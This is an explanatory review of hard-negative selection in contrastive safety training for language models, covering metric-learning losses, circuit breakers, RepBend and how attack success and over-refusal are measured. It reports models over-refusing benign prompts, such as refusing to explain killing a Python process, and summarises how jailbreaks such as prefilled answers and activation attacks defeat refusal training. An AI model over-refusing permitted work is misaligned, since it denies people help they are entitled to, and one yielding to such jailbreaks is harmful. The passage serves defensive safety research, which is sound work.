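# Hard Negative Selection in Contrastive Safety Training

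## What contrastive training does and what makes a negative hard

Contrastive safety training is a family of methods for making language models harder to misuse. Developers take a model that already refuses some harmful requests and train it further, so that harmful and benign content end up far apart in the model's internal encoding. Each training step compares some examples with others, and a person or an algorithm has to choose which ones. Comparing a request for a bomb recipe with a request for a soup recipe probably teaches the model little, because it already separates the two. Hard negative selection means choosing comparisons that the model still gets wrong. The idea comes from metric learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to measure how similar two things are. The choice of comparisons matters a great deal in metric learning, but it is much less clear whether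 it matters as much in safety training, where there have been few direct tests.

### Representations and distances

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, which is a list of numbers called activations. Researchers often use the last token's vector as the representation of the whole text at that layer, because by that point the model has processed everything before it. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) does this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each vector. A prompt is therefore a point in a 3,584-dimensional space, with a different position at each layer.

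The text being represented can be a prompt together with a response. *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning* (Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2025) uses h_l(x, y) for the representation of a prompt x and response y at layer l. It allows either Euclidean (straight-line) distance or cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Cosine distance is 1 minus cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

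### The triplet loss

Face recognition supplies the plainest example of training on distances. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn a photograph of a face into 128 numbers, so that photographs of one person lie close together and photographs of different people lie far apart. They trained on triplets of photographs. The anchor is the point of reference, the positive is another photograph of the same person, and the negative shows somebody else. The triplet loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

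L = ReLU(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here a, p and n are the representations of the anchor, the positive and the negative, and d is the distance between two representations. ReLU replaces numbers below zero with zero, so the loss is zero once the negative is farther from the anchor than the positive is, by at least the margin m. In *FaceNet*, d is the squared Euclidean distance and m is 0.2.

Take that margin, and a positive at distance 0.30 from the anchor. The loss then vanishes for any negative at 0.50 or beyond.

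| Negative | Distance from anchor | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.90 + 0.2 = −0.40 | 0 |
| Semi-hard | 0.40 | 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 0.20 | 0.30 − 0.20 + 0.2 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the strict sense, a hard negative lies closer to the anchor than the positive does, while a semi-hard negative lies farther away than the positive but still inside the margin. Many papers use "hard negative" more loosely for any negative that the model easily confuses with a positive.

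Training changes the model's weights according to the slope of the loss. The easy negative produces no slope, because at 0.89 or 0.91 the loss would still be zero. The model therefore learns nothing from that triplet, although processing it takes the same amount of computation. Schroff and colleagues gave this as their reason for selecting triplets. The semi-hard and hard negatives are both inside the margin, and both produce the same slope, one unit of loss per unit of distance.

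A negative's hardness changes as the model trains. One that was hard in the first hour may be easy in the tenth, because training has changed how the model represents it. Schroff and colleagues therefore searched for hard negatives anew within each batch, usually of around 1,800 faces. They did not search the whole training set, because mislabelled photographs would dominate the hardest cases. They also found semi-hard negatives safer early in training, because the hardest ones could make the model collapse, giving different inputs nearly the same representation.

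### InfoNCE

The triplet loss compares an anchor with one negative at a time. InfoNCE, a loss that van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced, sets one positive against many negatives at once. In the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) gives, and with the letters used above, the loss for one anchor is

L = −log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / ( exp(s(a, p)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(s(a, nᵢ)/τ) ) ]

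Here s is cosine similarity, n₁ to n_K are the K negatives, and the sum runs over all of them. The positive temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between candidates with slightly different similarities. The fraction in the square brackets can be read as the probability of picking the positive from K + 1 candidates, if more similar candidates are more likely to be picked. The loss shrinks as this probability approaches 1. Training averages the loss over many anchors.

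The three negatives from the table show how InfoNCE differs from the triplet loss. If the distances are cosine distances, the positive has similarity 0.70 and the easy, semi-hard and hard negatives have 0.10, 0.60 and 0.80. With τ at 0.1, the positive's probability is about 0.24 and the loss is about 1.41. Each negative's share of the gradient (the slope that drives learning) is proportional to its term in the sum, so among the negatives the hard one contributes about 88%, the semi-hard one 12%, and the easy one less than 0.1%. With τ at 1, the shares are much more even, at 43%, 35% and 21%. This arithmetic explains why hard negatives contribute more to the gradient, as *Does Negative Sampling Matter?*, a review of the field by Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), points out.

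InfoNCE thus weights negatives by hardness without anyone having to select them, but it cannot make up for near misses that are absent from the batch. An early speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues suggests how much their absence can matter. They kept the network and the loss the same, changed only the source of the negatives, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could identify speech sounds from the trained representations. When the negatives excluded the current recording, accuracy was 64.6% with negatives from the anchor's own speaker and 57.3% with negatives from a mix of speakers. Including the current recording in the mix raised the second figure to 64.6%. A likely explanation is that when the negatives come from other speakers, the network can identify the positive by voice alone, without encoding the sounds.

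### True and false negatives

In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) give two principles for choosing negatives. A negative should really differ in kind from the anchor, and the model should currently place it near the anchor. These principles conflict when labels are missing or unreliable, because the examples nearest the anchor are also the most likely to belong with it. A negative that belongs with the anchor is called a false negative. In *FaceNet*, this would be a second photograph of the same person filed under another name.

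Safety researchers also use "false negative" to mean a harmful prompt that a filter lets through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open safety filter, gives a false negative rate of 9.5% in that sense. From here on, the term has only its metric-learning meaning.

### Why safety training turned to representations

Refusal training uses example answers or human ratings to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to bypass this training and get a harmful answer. Jailbreaks often work. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) measured harmful compliance in the refusal-trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 12.4% with no attack and 84.9% when the attacker wrote the first words of the model's answer. They argue that refusal training supervises only the output, so the internal states that lead to harmful text stay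 reachable once an attacker gets past the initial refusal. This is consistent with research cited in *RAS* (2026), which found that refusal can be concentrated in the first few tokens of a reply. Representation-level safety training applies the loss directly to the model's internal vectors, on the reasoning that many different attacks must pass through similar harmful states. Circuit breakers, the method of Zou and colleagues, push the vectors for harmful content away from their original positions. Refusal training has also changed since then, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes models trained for the safety of what they write, which can answer a doubtful request with a safe and useful redirection.

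Simko and colleagues applied the triplet loss to this setting, using a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. When the anchor is the new model's representation of a benign exchange, the positive is the frozen model's representation of the same exchange, and the negative is the average of the new model's harmful representations in the batch. When the anchor is the new model's representation of a harmful exchange, the positive is that harmful average, and the negative is the frozen model's representation of the same exchange. Training therefore keeps benign representations where they were and moves harmful ones away from their old positions and toward each other. The selection question here is which exchanges go into the batch. The loss does not pair a particular harmful text with its closest benign counterpart.

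### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Two numbers serve to judge the result. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts that a judge rates as having produced harmful output. *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used test suite, defines it as

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the attack prompts, y is the harmful behaviour they aim at, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i, and c is a judge that returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

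The same formula can give very different results depending on, among other things, what counts as an attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether a percentage refers to single answers or to requests with at least one success among several tries. Simko and colleagues attacked one of their defended models by altering its input vectors directly, using six settings for each of 41 harmful requests. The success rate was 24% when averaged over the settings, but 66% when a request counted as broken if any of the six settings succeeded.

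Measured attack success also depends on the judge. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same 1,040 answers, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3, to eight automatic judges. The success rate for a single model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across judges. One judge rated Llama-2 as more vulnerable and another rated Llama-3 as more vulnerable, while a human annotator found hardly any difference. A gap of a few percentage points between two training sets is therefore weak evidence unless it also appears with a different judge.

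A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Papers therefore also measure over-refusal, the share of benign test prompts that a model refuses, or its opposite, the compliance rate. The standard test is *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a handwritten set of 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones in vocabulary and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. Newer models still over-refuse, and vocabulary is not the only trigger. The benign prompts in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) present a harmless request in the form of a jailbreak, such as role play or a hypothetical frame, and an 8-billion-parameter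 model refused them in 17.5% of its answers.

### Two kinds of near miss

Papers on safety training use "hard negative" for two opposite things. Simko and colleagues mean harmful content whose representation closely resembles that of benign content. Balani and Panda mean benign prompts that resemble harmful requests, and *HaloGuard 1.0* similarly uses "benign hard negatives" for prompts that are worded similarly to harmful ones but differ in intent. Both usages are valid because negatives come from the class, harmful or benign, that the anchor does not belong to. The two kinds require different data and guard against different failures, so they need separate names, near-miss unsafe examples for the harmful content and near-miss safe examples for the benign.

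"How can I kill a Python process?" is a near-miss safe example. It asks about stopping a computer program, and Röttger and colleagues pair a similar prompt with one about killing a person. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) reports that a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B refused to answer this question, saying it could not help with illegal or harmful activities. Near-miss unsafe examples are harder to illustrate. Simko and colleagues produce theirs with a small network that they insert between two layers and train to bring out harmful responses, so the resemblance is in the activations and may not show in the wording.

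Prompts with similar wording can still be easy to separate by a model's internal activations. Balani and Panda trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for English prompts and tested it on the safe and unsafe halves of XSTest. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The score in English was 0.997, so prompts written to look alike were almost perfectly separable inside the model. In Telugu, the score was 0.791 on the same prompts, compared with 0.998 when the harmless prompts were unrelated. A high score does not prove that the distances between the groups are large, because a classifier needs only some direction that divides them. Separability can also vary by layer. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues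 (2026) plotted harmful prompts and safe look-alikes in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They could tell the groups apart at layer 13 but saw them overlap increasingly in deeper layers. This is a visual impression from a two-dimensional projection, but it suggests that the same prompt can be an easy negative at one layer and a hard one at a deeper layer.

### The bottleneck claim

The claim that hard negative selection is the bottleneck of contrastive safety training means that, when the training objective, data volume and compute are fixed, the choice of near-miss examples accounts for most of the difference in robustness between the resulting models. Robustness here means a low attack success rate, and a gain in robustness matters little if the model achieves it by refusing harmless requests.

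Calling selection the bottleneck is a much stronger claim than saying that hard negatives help. They could help in every experiment and still matter less than, say, the mix of topics or the style of the refusals in the training data. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026), a study of how to pick jailbreak prompts for safety training, isolates the effect of prompt selection on robustness by keeping two benign examples for every harmful one and drawing all refusals from the same 20 templates. Chen and colleagues instead isolated the effect of the method by retraining rival methods on data built in the same way as their own. To support the bottleneck claim, one would want both measurements, on the same model and under the same attacks, because a large effect of selection may still be smaller than the effect of a better loss.

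Researchers disagree about what matters most in contrastive safety training. One view, the closest to metric learning, is that the choice of negatives decides the outcome, because a model learns only from comparisons it has not yet mastered. Another is that the training objective matters more, and that a loss that targets the right arrangement of representations will produce most of the benefit even with randomly chosen examples. Researchers concerned with over-refusal tend to think the missing examples are safe prompts that look harmful, without which a model comes to treat alarming words as harmful requests.

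## The view that the choice of negatives decides the outcome

Under the triplet loss, a negative that is already farther from the anchor than the positive by at least the margin produces zero loss, so the model learns nothing from it. Researchers who hold this view argue that learning therefore depends on how many triplets don't yet meet the margin. If two teams used the same model, loss and amount of data, the team with mostly easy negatives would see little improvement.

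### The zero-gradient argument

Suppose that 98% of randomly chosen negatives already satisfy the margin, so their triplets contribute nothing to training. The chance that a batch of 16 triplets provides no training signal is then 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. As the model improves and 99.8% of random negatives satisfy the margin, that chance rises to about 97%. At the original 98% rate, increasing the batch size to 256 reduces the chance to less than 1%, but on average 98% of the triplets still contribute nothing.

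*Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (Wu, Manmatha and colleagues, 2017) gives a geometric reason to expect figures like these. Representations scaled to length 1 all lie on the surface of a sphere. If they are spread evenly over a sphere in n dimensions, and n is large, the distance between two random points is close to normally distributed, with mean √2 and variance 1/(2n). With 128 dimensions, about 95% of random pairs are between 1.29 and 1.54 apart, so a loss that only pushes negatives out to a distance of 1 would have no effect on almost any random negative.

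Wu and colleagues found much the same pattern in real image representations. Distances between photographs of different products had a bell-shaped distribution after one pass through the training data, and it narrowed as training went on. But a language model's training does not spread its activations evenly over a sphere, so the exact figures do not carry over to safety training.

### A sampler with adjustable hardness

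The obvious remedy is to use only the hardest negatives, but that can destabilise training, which is why *FaceNet* used semi-hard ones. Robinson and colleagues propose something more gradual. For an anchor x, they choose a negative x⁻ with probability

q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β · s(x, x⁻)) · p(x⁻)

Here s is the similarity of the two representations (their dot product), p is the ordinary distribution of the data, and β sets how strongly the sampler favours hard negatives. At β = 0, the sampler draws at random from p. For three equally common negatives with similarities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the shares are 47%, 32% and 21% at β = 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at β = 5.

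Robinson and colleagues keep the random batch and give each negative's term in the InfoNCE loss a weight that grows with its similarity to the anchor, which takes two extra lines of code. They also apply a correction for false negatives. The method adds almost no overhead, but it can only reweight negatives that are already in the batch.

As β grows without limit, each anchor is in effect compared only with the worst negative available. They also prove that, with infinitely many negatives, the best representation in this limit puts every member of a class at a single point and spaces the classes as far apart as possible. With two classes, such as harmful and benign, the points are on opposite sides of the sphere. Safety training cannot aim for this ideal, because a language model that represented all benign text identically could not answer questions. It also has to keep benign representations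 close to where they were before training.

The experiments compared the sampler with SimCLR, a method that treats altered copies of one image as positives and the other images in the batch as negatives. They measured the quality of the finished representations by the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on them. With 510 negatives per image, the sampler raised accuracy over SimCLR by 7.3 percentage points on STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100. Part of the gain came from the false-negative correction, since the sampler beat a version with only the correction by 3.2 and 1.9 points. On tinyImageNet, accuracy was 53.4% for SimCLR, 53.7% with the correction alone and 57.0% with hard sampling. On CIFAR10, the gain was slight and disappeared as the number of negatives increased.

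The training speeds fit the gradient argument better than the final scores do. Hard sampling needed 60 passes through the data on STL10, and 125 on CIFAR100, to match what SimCLR reached in 400. A large saving in time with a smaller gain in final quality is what one would expect if easy negatives mainly waste computation. Robinson and colleagues only speculate that stronger gradients explain part of the speed-up.

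On the image tasks, accuracy could fall when β became large. When Robinson and colleagues used class labels to choose the positives, which also made the false-negative correction more accurate, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off. They suggest that a high β concentrates on the nearest examples, many of which belong to the anchor's own class, and that without labels the correction removes only some of them. On this reading, accuracy fell because of these false negatives, not because the negatives were hard.

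### How far sampling alone moved the scores

Robinson and colleagues changed the negatives but kept the basic form of the loss. Wu and colleagues varied both the negatives and the loss, which makes their experiment more useful for judging whether the choice of negatives matters most. They used Stanford Online Products, about 120,000 photographs of 22,634 products, training on half of the products and testing on the other half. They kept the network design, data and training length fixed. The score is Recall@1, the percentage of test photographs whose nearest neighbour shows the same product.

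| Loss | Random | Semi-hard | Distance-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 30.1 | 49.4 | 39.2 |
| Triplet, squared distance | not tested | 49.7 | 53.4 |
| Triplet, plain distance | not tested | 47.4 | 54.5 |
| Margin-based | 37.5 | 61.0 | 61.7 |

The contrastive loss here works on pairs, pulling positives toward distance zero and pushing negatives out to a fixed distance. Wu and colleagues' margin-based loss only requires positives to fall inside a learned boundary and negatives outside it, with some room on each side. They also designed distance-weighted sampling, which makes rare distances as likely to appear as common ones, with a cap so that extremely close negatives do not dominate.

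With the loss held fixed, switching from random to semi-hard sampling added 19.3 points for the contrastive loss and 23.5 for the margin-based loss. A similar gap appeared at batch sizes of 40, 80 and 120, where the margin-based loss scored between 37.5 and 41.9 with random sampling and between 60.5 and 61.7 with distance-weighted sampling. When both used semi-hard negatives, the contrastive loss scored within 0.3 points of the squared-distance triplet loss. Wu and colleagues conclude that much of the triplet loss's reputation came from the sampling usually used with it.

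"Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning" describes the role of sampling as "equal or more important" than that of the loss, but its results support "equal" better than "more". With semi-hard sampling, the best loss beat the worst by 13.6 points. With distance-weighted sampling, the gap was 22.5 points, although the contrastive loss may have scored too low there because the researchers could not find good settings for it. Starting from a network already trained on another image collection raised the best score from 61.7 to 72.7. Safety training always begins with a trained model, so it may have less to gain from sampling than the networks in the loss comparisons, which were trained from scratch.

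In recommendation systems, the choice of negatives can improve or worsen results. Yang and colleagues compared samplers on Yelp data, using the same type of network throughout. The best sampler improved on random negatives by 14%. Choosing negatives by their popularity made training 1.6 times faster but the results 24% worse.

### Evidence from text retrieval

Search is closer to safety training than work on photographs is, because the items are texts and many recent systems start from a language model. A retrieval model represents a query and documents as vectors and returns the documents nearest to the query. During training, the query is the anchor, a relevant document is the positive, and irrelevant documents are the negatives. "Mining" means searching a collection for irrelevant documents that look relevant.

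Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, call the selection of negatives "a decisive factor" in a model's performance. They trace progress on MS MARCO, a web-search benchmark, using MRR@10, which is the average over queries of 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant result, counting only the top ten. Training with random negatives gave 0.261. Negatives mined with BM25, a keyword-matching formula, gave 0.299. ANCE, which repeatedly searches the collection for negatives using the model being trained, reached 0.330. The gain from ANCE fits the idea that a negative's hardness changes during training, so a list made at the start goes out of date.

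*LLM2IR* (Yang, 2026), a thesis on turning language models into retrieval models without labelled data, provides a striking recent example. The anchor is a random stretch of 64 tokens from a document, and the positive is another piece of the same document. The negatives are other documents in the batch plus seven that BM25 finds for each document. Without the mined negatives, the training loss fell to zero after the first batch. Yang suggests that the two pieces often overlapped, so the model could identify the positive from the shared words. The speech experiment by van den Oord and colleagues points to a similar shortcut, in which the model could use the speaker's voice to identify the positive. Yang's finding concerns the training loss, and the thesis has no table comparing retrieval scores with and without mined negatives.

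It is also surprising at first sight, because Yang used a form of InfoNCE, which has no margin and never quite reaches zero. The explanation is probably the temperature of 0.05, since a low temperature can act much like a margin. If the positive has a similarity of 0.9 and each of 63 negatives has 0.3, the loss at a temperature of 0.05 is about 0.0004, which looks like zero on a training chart. At a temperature of 1 it would be 3.57.

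Developers of current retrieval systems treat hard-negative mining as standard practice. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), a report on models that search images of document pages, states that the efficiency of contrastive learning "hinges on the availability of hard-negatives". *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) calls mining a key factor. After fine-tuning with mined negatives, its two small models improved from 0.523 to 0.556 and from 0.559 to 0.576 on NDCG@10. This score ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The fine-tuning also used better data, so the gains cannot be attributed to the negatives alone. In *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) argue that the sampling strategy is often more critical than the learning rate or model depth, because a model learns to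 distinguish "only what it is explicitly forced to differentiate".

In *CA-HNM* (October 2026), Lê, Abel and Laforge report a controlled comparison that complicates this consensus. They trained two text encoders with two losses on two collections of educational material, and repeated each run with ten random seeds. They compared random negatives, the nearest non-relevant documents, negatives that break a rule about the subject matter (such as teaching a prerequisite instead of the topic in question), and a control group with similar search ranks. The choice made a large difference in some settings. With the encoder E5 and the triplet loss on one collection, NDCG@10 ranged from 0.016 for the nearest documents to 0.295 for the rule-breaking ones.

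Random negatives scored best in five of the eight settings. Two of those five used the triplet loss, where the zero-gradient argument predicts that random negatives should do worst. The comparison does not include the encoders before fine-tuning, so random negatives may have scored best partly because they changed the encoders little and therefore did little damage. The collections are also small, and the scores on one are based on only 32 queries. Despite these limits, the results support the claim that the choice of negatives can decide the outcome, and they count against the simpler rule that harder negatives are better.

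### From retrieval to safety

Language models already refuse most plainly harmful requests. Simko and colleagues argue that representations gathered from such requests are therefore "not truly informative of dangerous model behavior". Citing Robinson and colleagues as inspiration, they propose generating harder harmful representations by attacking the model's activations during training.

*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before any further training, gave harmful answers to only 1.1% of the prompts in ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests. Prompts written as jailbreaks often failed too. The researchers sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 such prompts. Just over half of the prompts (2,607) never drew a harmful answer, and another 2,388 drew one in some tries but not all. The easier half of this second group consisted mostly of prompts that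 drew three or fewer harmful answers. Only about 1,200 of the 5,000 prompts drew harmful answers in roughly a tenth of the tries or more. A training set drawn at random from such a pool would consist largely of prompts that the model already handles.

Shortcuts like the one in Yang's thesis are a further concern. Simko and colleagues took 10,000 benign examples from UltraChat, a collection of conversations about subjects such as art, history and technology, and 10,000 harmful ones from two collections that include many jailbreaks. These sources differ in topic and style as well as harmfulness, so a model could probably separate much of the data without representing harm, just as a retrieval model can match overlapping words without representing meaning. Near misses would prevent this, because a harmful and a benign text on the same topic and in the same style differ in little except the harm.

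However, "easy" describes the model's answers in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* and distances between representations in the triplet loss. A model might reliably refuse a request even if the request's middle-layer representation lies close to that of a harmless one. Simko and colleagues also train on harmful requests together with harmful answers, so the model processes dangerous text that it would have refused to write. That probably makes plain requests more informative than their refusal rate suggests.

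### What the argument needs

The zero-gradient argument applies only to a loss that saturates, meaning that it falls to zero, or close to it, once an example is far enough away. That requires a margin or a similar cut-off. The triplet loss has one, and so does the circuit-breaker loss, which Simko and colleagues interpret as an older contrastive loss with a margin of 1 in cosine distance. Its term for harmful examples vanishes once the new representation is perpendicular to the old one. The contrastive loss on pairs has a cut-off for negatives only, and Shah and colleagues point out that it keeps pulling positives together even when they are already well separated from the negatives. Representation Bending, a safety method related to circuit breakers, pushes harmful representations away without limit, so even easy harmful examples keep contributing to the gradient. Simko and colleagues note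 that its distance terms can grow to infinity unless training stops at the right time.

Even with a margin, the argument fits some parts of safety training better than others. In the loss of Simko and colleagues, the negative for a harmful exchange is the frozen model's representation of the same exchange. Before the first update, the new model and the frozen one are identical, so the distance between anchor and negative is zero. The loss is then

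L = d(a, p) + m

which is above zero for every harmful exchange, whether it is a plain request or an elaborate jailbreak. No harmful example is easy at the start. It only becomes easy after training has moved it.

Benign exchanges start from the opposite position. The anchor coincides with its positive, so d(a, p) is zero and the loss is

L = ReLU(m − d(a, n))

where n is the average harmful representation in the batch. With a margin of 0.5, a benign exchange at distance 0.9 from that average contributes nothing, while one at distance 0.3 contributes 0.2. In this method, then, the zero-gradient argument applies at first to benign examples, and the ones it favours are near-miss safe examples. The case for near-miss unsafe examples has to rest mainly on coverage. Moving the representations of plain requests may leave untouched the ones that a jailbreak produces.

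Near misses also have to be available. Wu and colleagues could find them with little extra computation because the distances within a batch were already known. Choosing the negatives took at most 0.0043 seconds per batch, compared with 0.55 seconds for the training computation. A search engine's developers can look through millions of existing documents. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, by contrast, required generating and judging 320,000 answers, 64 for each of 5,000 prompts. It also ranked the prompts by their difficulty for the model before training, and that difficulty can change as the weights do. The hardest cases may be attacks that nobody has invented yet, which a search through existing prompts can't find.

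Finally, the labels have to be right, and mining tends to pick up mislabeled examples because it looks for ones that resemble the other class. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of the top-ranked unlabeled passages in one retrieval dataset were relevant. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* therefore discards any candidate whose similarity to the query is at least 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, for example, candidates at 0.76 or above are discarded. This cap removes many false negatives, but it also removes the hardest true negatives, which on this view could be the most important examples in safety training.

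## The view that the training objective matters more

The training objective determines which representations move together, which move apart, and how far. If it accounts for most of a model's robustness, searching for near misses would add little. Much of the evidence comes from three losses, published in 2024 and 2025, that all compare the model in training with a frozen copy of the original.

In the formulas below, r is the frozen model's representation of a text and r′ is the new model's representation of the same text. The subscripts b and h mark benign and harmful texts.

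### Circuit breakers

The circuit-breaker loss of Zou and colleagues has two terms:

L = c_h · ReLU(cos(r_h, r′_h)) + c_b · ‖r_b − r′_b‖

The first term is the cosine similarity between the old and new representations of a harmful text. It starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the two are perpendicular. Negative similarities count as 0, so a harmful text at 0.6 contributes 0.6 and one at −0.1 contributes nothing. The second term is the Euclidean distance that a benign text's representation has moved, so reducing it keeps benign representations in place.

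The weights c_h and c_b change during training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, c_h falls from 10 to 5 over 150 steps while c_b rises from 0 to 5, so training begins by disrupting harmful representations and gradually puts more weight on preserving benign ones. The run takes 20 minutes on one GPU. Averaged over plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B-Instruct.

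This loss does not specify where harmful representations should go. A space with thousands of dimensions has very many directions perpendicular to any given one, so the representations of two harmful texts may end up in unrelated places. In practice, the model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text.

### Representation Bending

Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, introduced a loss that does specify a destination. Their method, RepBend, minimises

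L = ½‖r_b − r′_b‖ − α‖r_h − r′_h‖ − β·S + γ·KL

The first term again keeps benign texts in place, and the second pushes harmful texts away from their old positions. S is the average cosine similarity between the new representations of harmful prompts, so increasing it gathers them into a cluster. KL measures how much the new model's next-word probabilities for benign text differ from the old model's. The weights α, β and γ are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3.

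The "benign" texts here include harmful requests followed by refusals. S also covers harmful requests, whether the model answered or refused them. One term holds the refusals in place and another draws them together with the harmful answers, so the cluster should form near the refusals. This fits the stated aim of moving harmful queries toward a single "refusal-like" direction.

The push on harmful texts has no limit, so training has to stop after a chosen number of steps, which was 450 for Llama 3 and 300 for Mistral. Yousefpour and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sometimes sensitive to its settings, especially the weights of the loss terms.

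They also tested the effect of individual terms in the objective. Setting β to zero, which removes the clustering, made Llama 3 much more likely to give harmful answers. A small positive β restored safety, and larger values changed little. Setting γ to zero increased over-refusal, while a large γ increased the attack success rate. The training texts stayed the same, so these effects come from the objective alone.

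### The triplet loss as a general form

Simko and colleagues add two things to these methods, a margin that stops the push and a term that separates benign from harmful texts. Let c be the average of the new model's harmful representations in the current batch. The terms for a benign and a harmful text are

L_b = ReLU( d(r_b, r′_b) − d(r′_b, c) + m_b )

L_h = ReLU( d(r′_h, c) − d(r′_h, r_h) + m_h )

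The benign term here follows the paper's training algorithm, which differs from its printed equation. The equation has a harmful representation in place of r′_b, so it would not push benign texts away from harmful ones. The total loss is 0.5·L_b + 0.4·L_h, with L_b and L_h each averaged over the batch, plus 0.9 times a KL term like RepBend's.

The distance d is an equal mix of Euclidean and cosine distance, and the margins m_b and m_h are 500 and 1,500. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so with margins this large, the Euclidean part almost entirely determines when a term reaches zero.

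Simko and colleagues show that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case. In the benign term, they use squared Euclidean distance for the positive, drop the distance to c and set the margin to zero, which leaves

L_b = ReLU(‖r_b − r′_b‖²) = ‖r_b − r′_b‖²

This matches the circuit-breaker term except that Zou and colleagues' own algorithm does not square the distance. In the harmful term, they drop the distance to c, use cosine distance for the negative and set the margin to 1:

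L_h = ReLU( 0 − (1 − cos(r′_h, r_h)) + 1 ) = ReLU( cos(r′_h, r_h) )

RepBend takes a little more work. Its benign term is the same, with plain instead of squared distance. For the harmful term, they choose cosine distance to the mean, Euclidean distance to the old position and a very large margin M. With the signs that the argument requires (the printed proof reverses two of them), this gives

L_h = ReLU( β·d_cos(r′_h, c) − α‖r′_h − r_h‖ + M )

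While the expression in brackets is positive, the ReLU has no effect and the constant M does not change the slope. That leaves RepBend's push away from the old position and a pull toward the other harmful texts.

The remaining step is to show that pulling each text toward the mean serves the same goal as raising S. Take n vectors of length 1 whose average has length ℓ. Their average similarity to each other is (nℓ² − 1)/(n − 1), and their average similarity to the mean is ℓ. Both quantities increase with ℓ, so a loss that raises either one rewards the same clustering. For 16 vectors with ℓ = 0.5, however, the first is 0.20 and the second is 0.50, so the two losses share a goal but are not identical. This comparison also leaves out the KL term and the refusals in RepBend's cluster.

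The derivation lets Simko and colleagues switch the terms on one at a time in their experiments, but a loss that contains two others as special cases is not automatically better than they are.

### What serves as the negative

| | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Triplet loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign text is pulled toward | its old position | its old position | its old position |
| Benign text is pushed away from | nothing | nothing | the mean of the batch's harmful texts |
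| Harmful text is pulled toward | nothing | other harmful prompts | the mean of the batch's harmful texts |
| Harmful text is pushed away from | its old position | its old position | its old position |
| The push on harmful text stops | when old and new are perpendicular | never | when the margin is met |

In all three losses, the only negative for a harmful text is its own old position, so a sampler like the one by Robinson and colleagues would have nothing to choose from.

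Only the triplet loss compares benign texts with harmful ones, and it does so through an average, which can hide a harmful text that is close to a benign one. Suppose a batch contains 16 harmful texts and, for simplicity, that all representations lie on a line. A benign text is at 0, where it started, 15 harmful texts are at 1,000, and one near-miss unsafe example is at 100. The mean of the harmful texts is about 944. With a margin of 500, the benign term is ReLU(0 − 944 + 500), which is zero, even though one harmful text is only 100 away. If the loss compared the benign text with its nearest harmful neighbour, the term would be 400.

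The metric-learning results on mining do not carry over directly to these safety methods. A better sampler in those experiments changed which negative each anchor was paired with. Choosing different harmful texts in the safety methods mainly changes the set of anchors, so any benefit would have to come from covering a wider range of harmful text.

Harmful texts also keep contributing to the loss for a long time, because it reaches zero only when a text is 1,500 farther from its old position than from the mean. Simko and colleagues call the choice of positives and negatives important and suggest trying alternatives to the batch mean. Using the nearest harmful neighbour as the negative would test hard negative mining much more directly.

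### The same data under different losses

If the objective matters most, changing the loss while keeping the training data should change the results substantially. Yousefpour and colleagues made such a comparison by training RepBend and several rival methods on 10,000 examples drawn at random from each of three collections. The attack success rates below are averages over eight tests, three of which require access to the model's internals or control over the start of its answer. The last column shows the share of benign, jailbreak-style prompts that Llama 3 answered.

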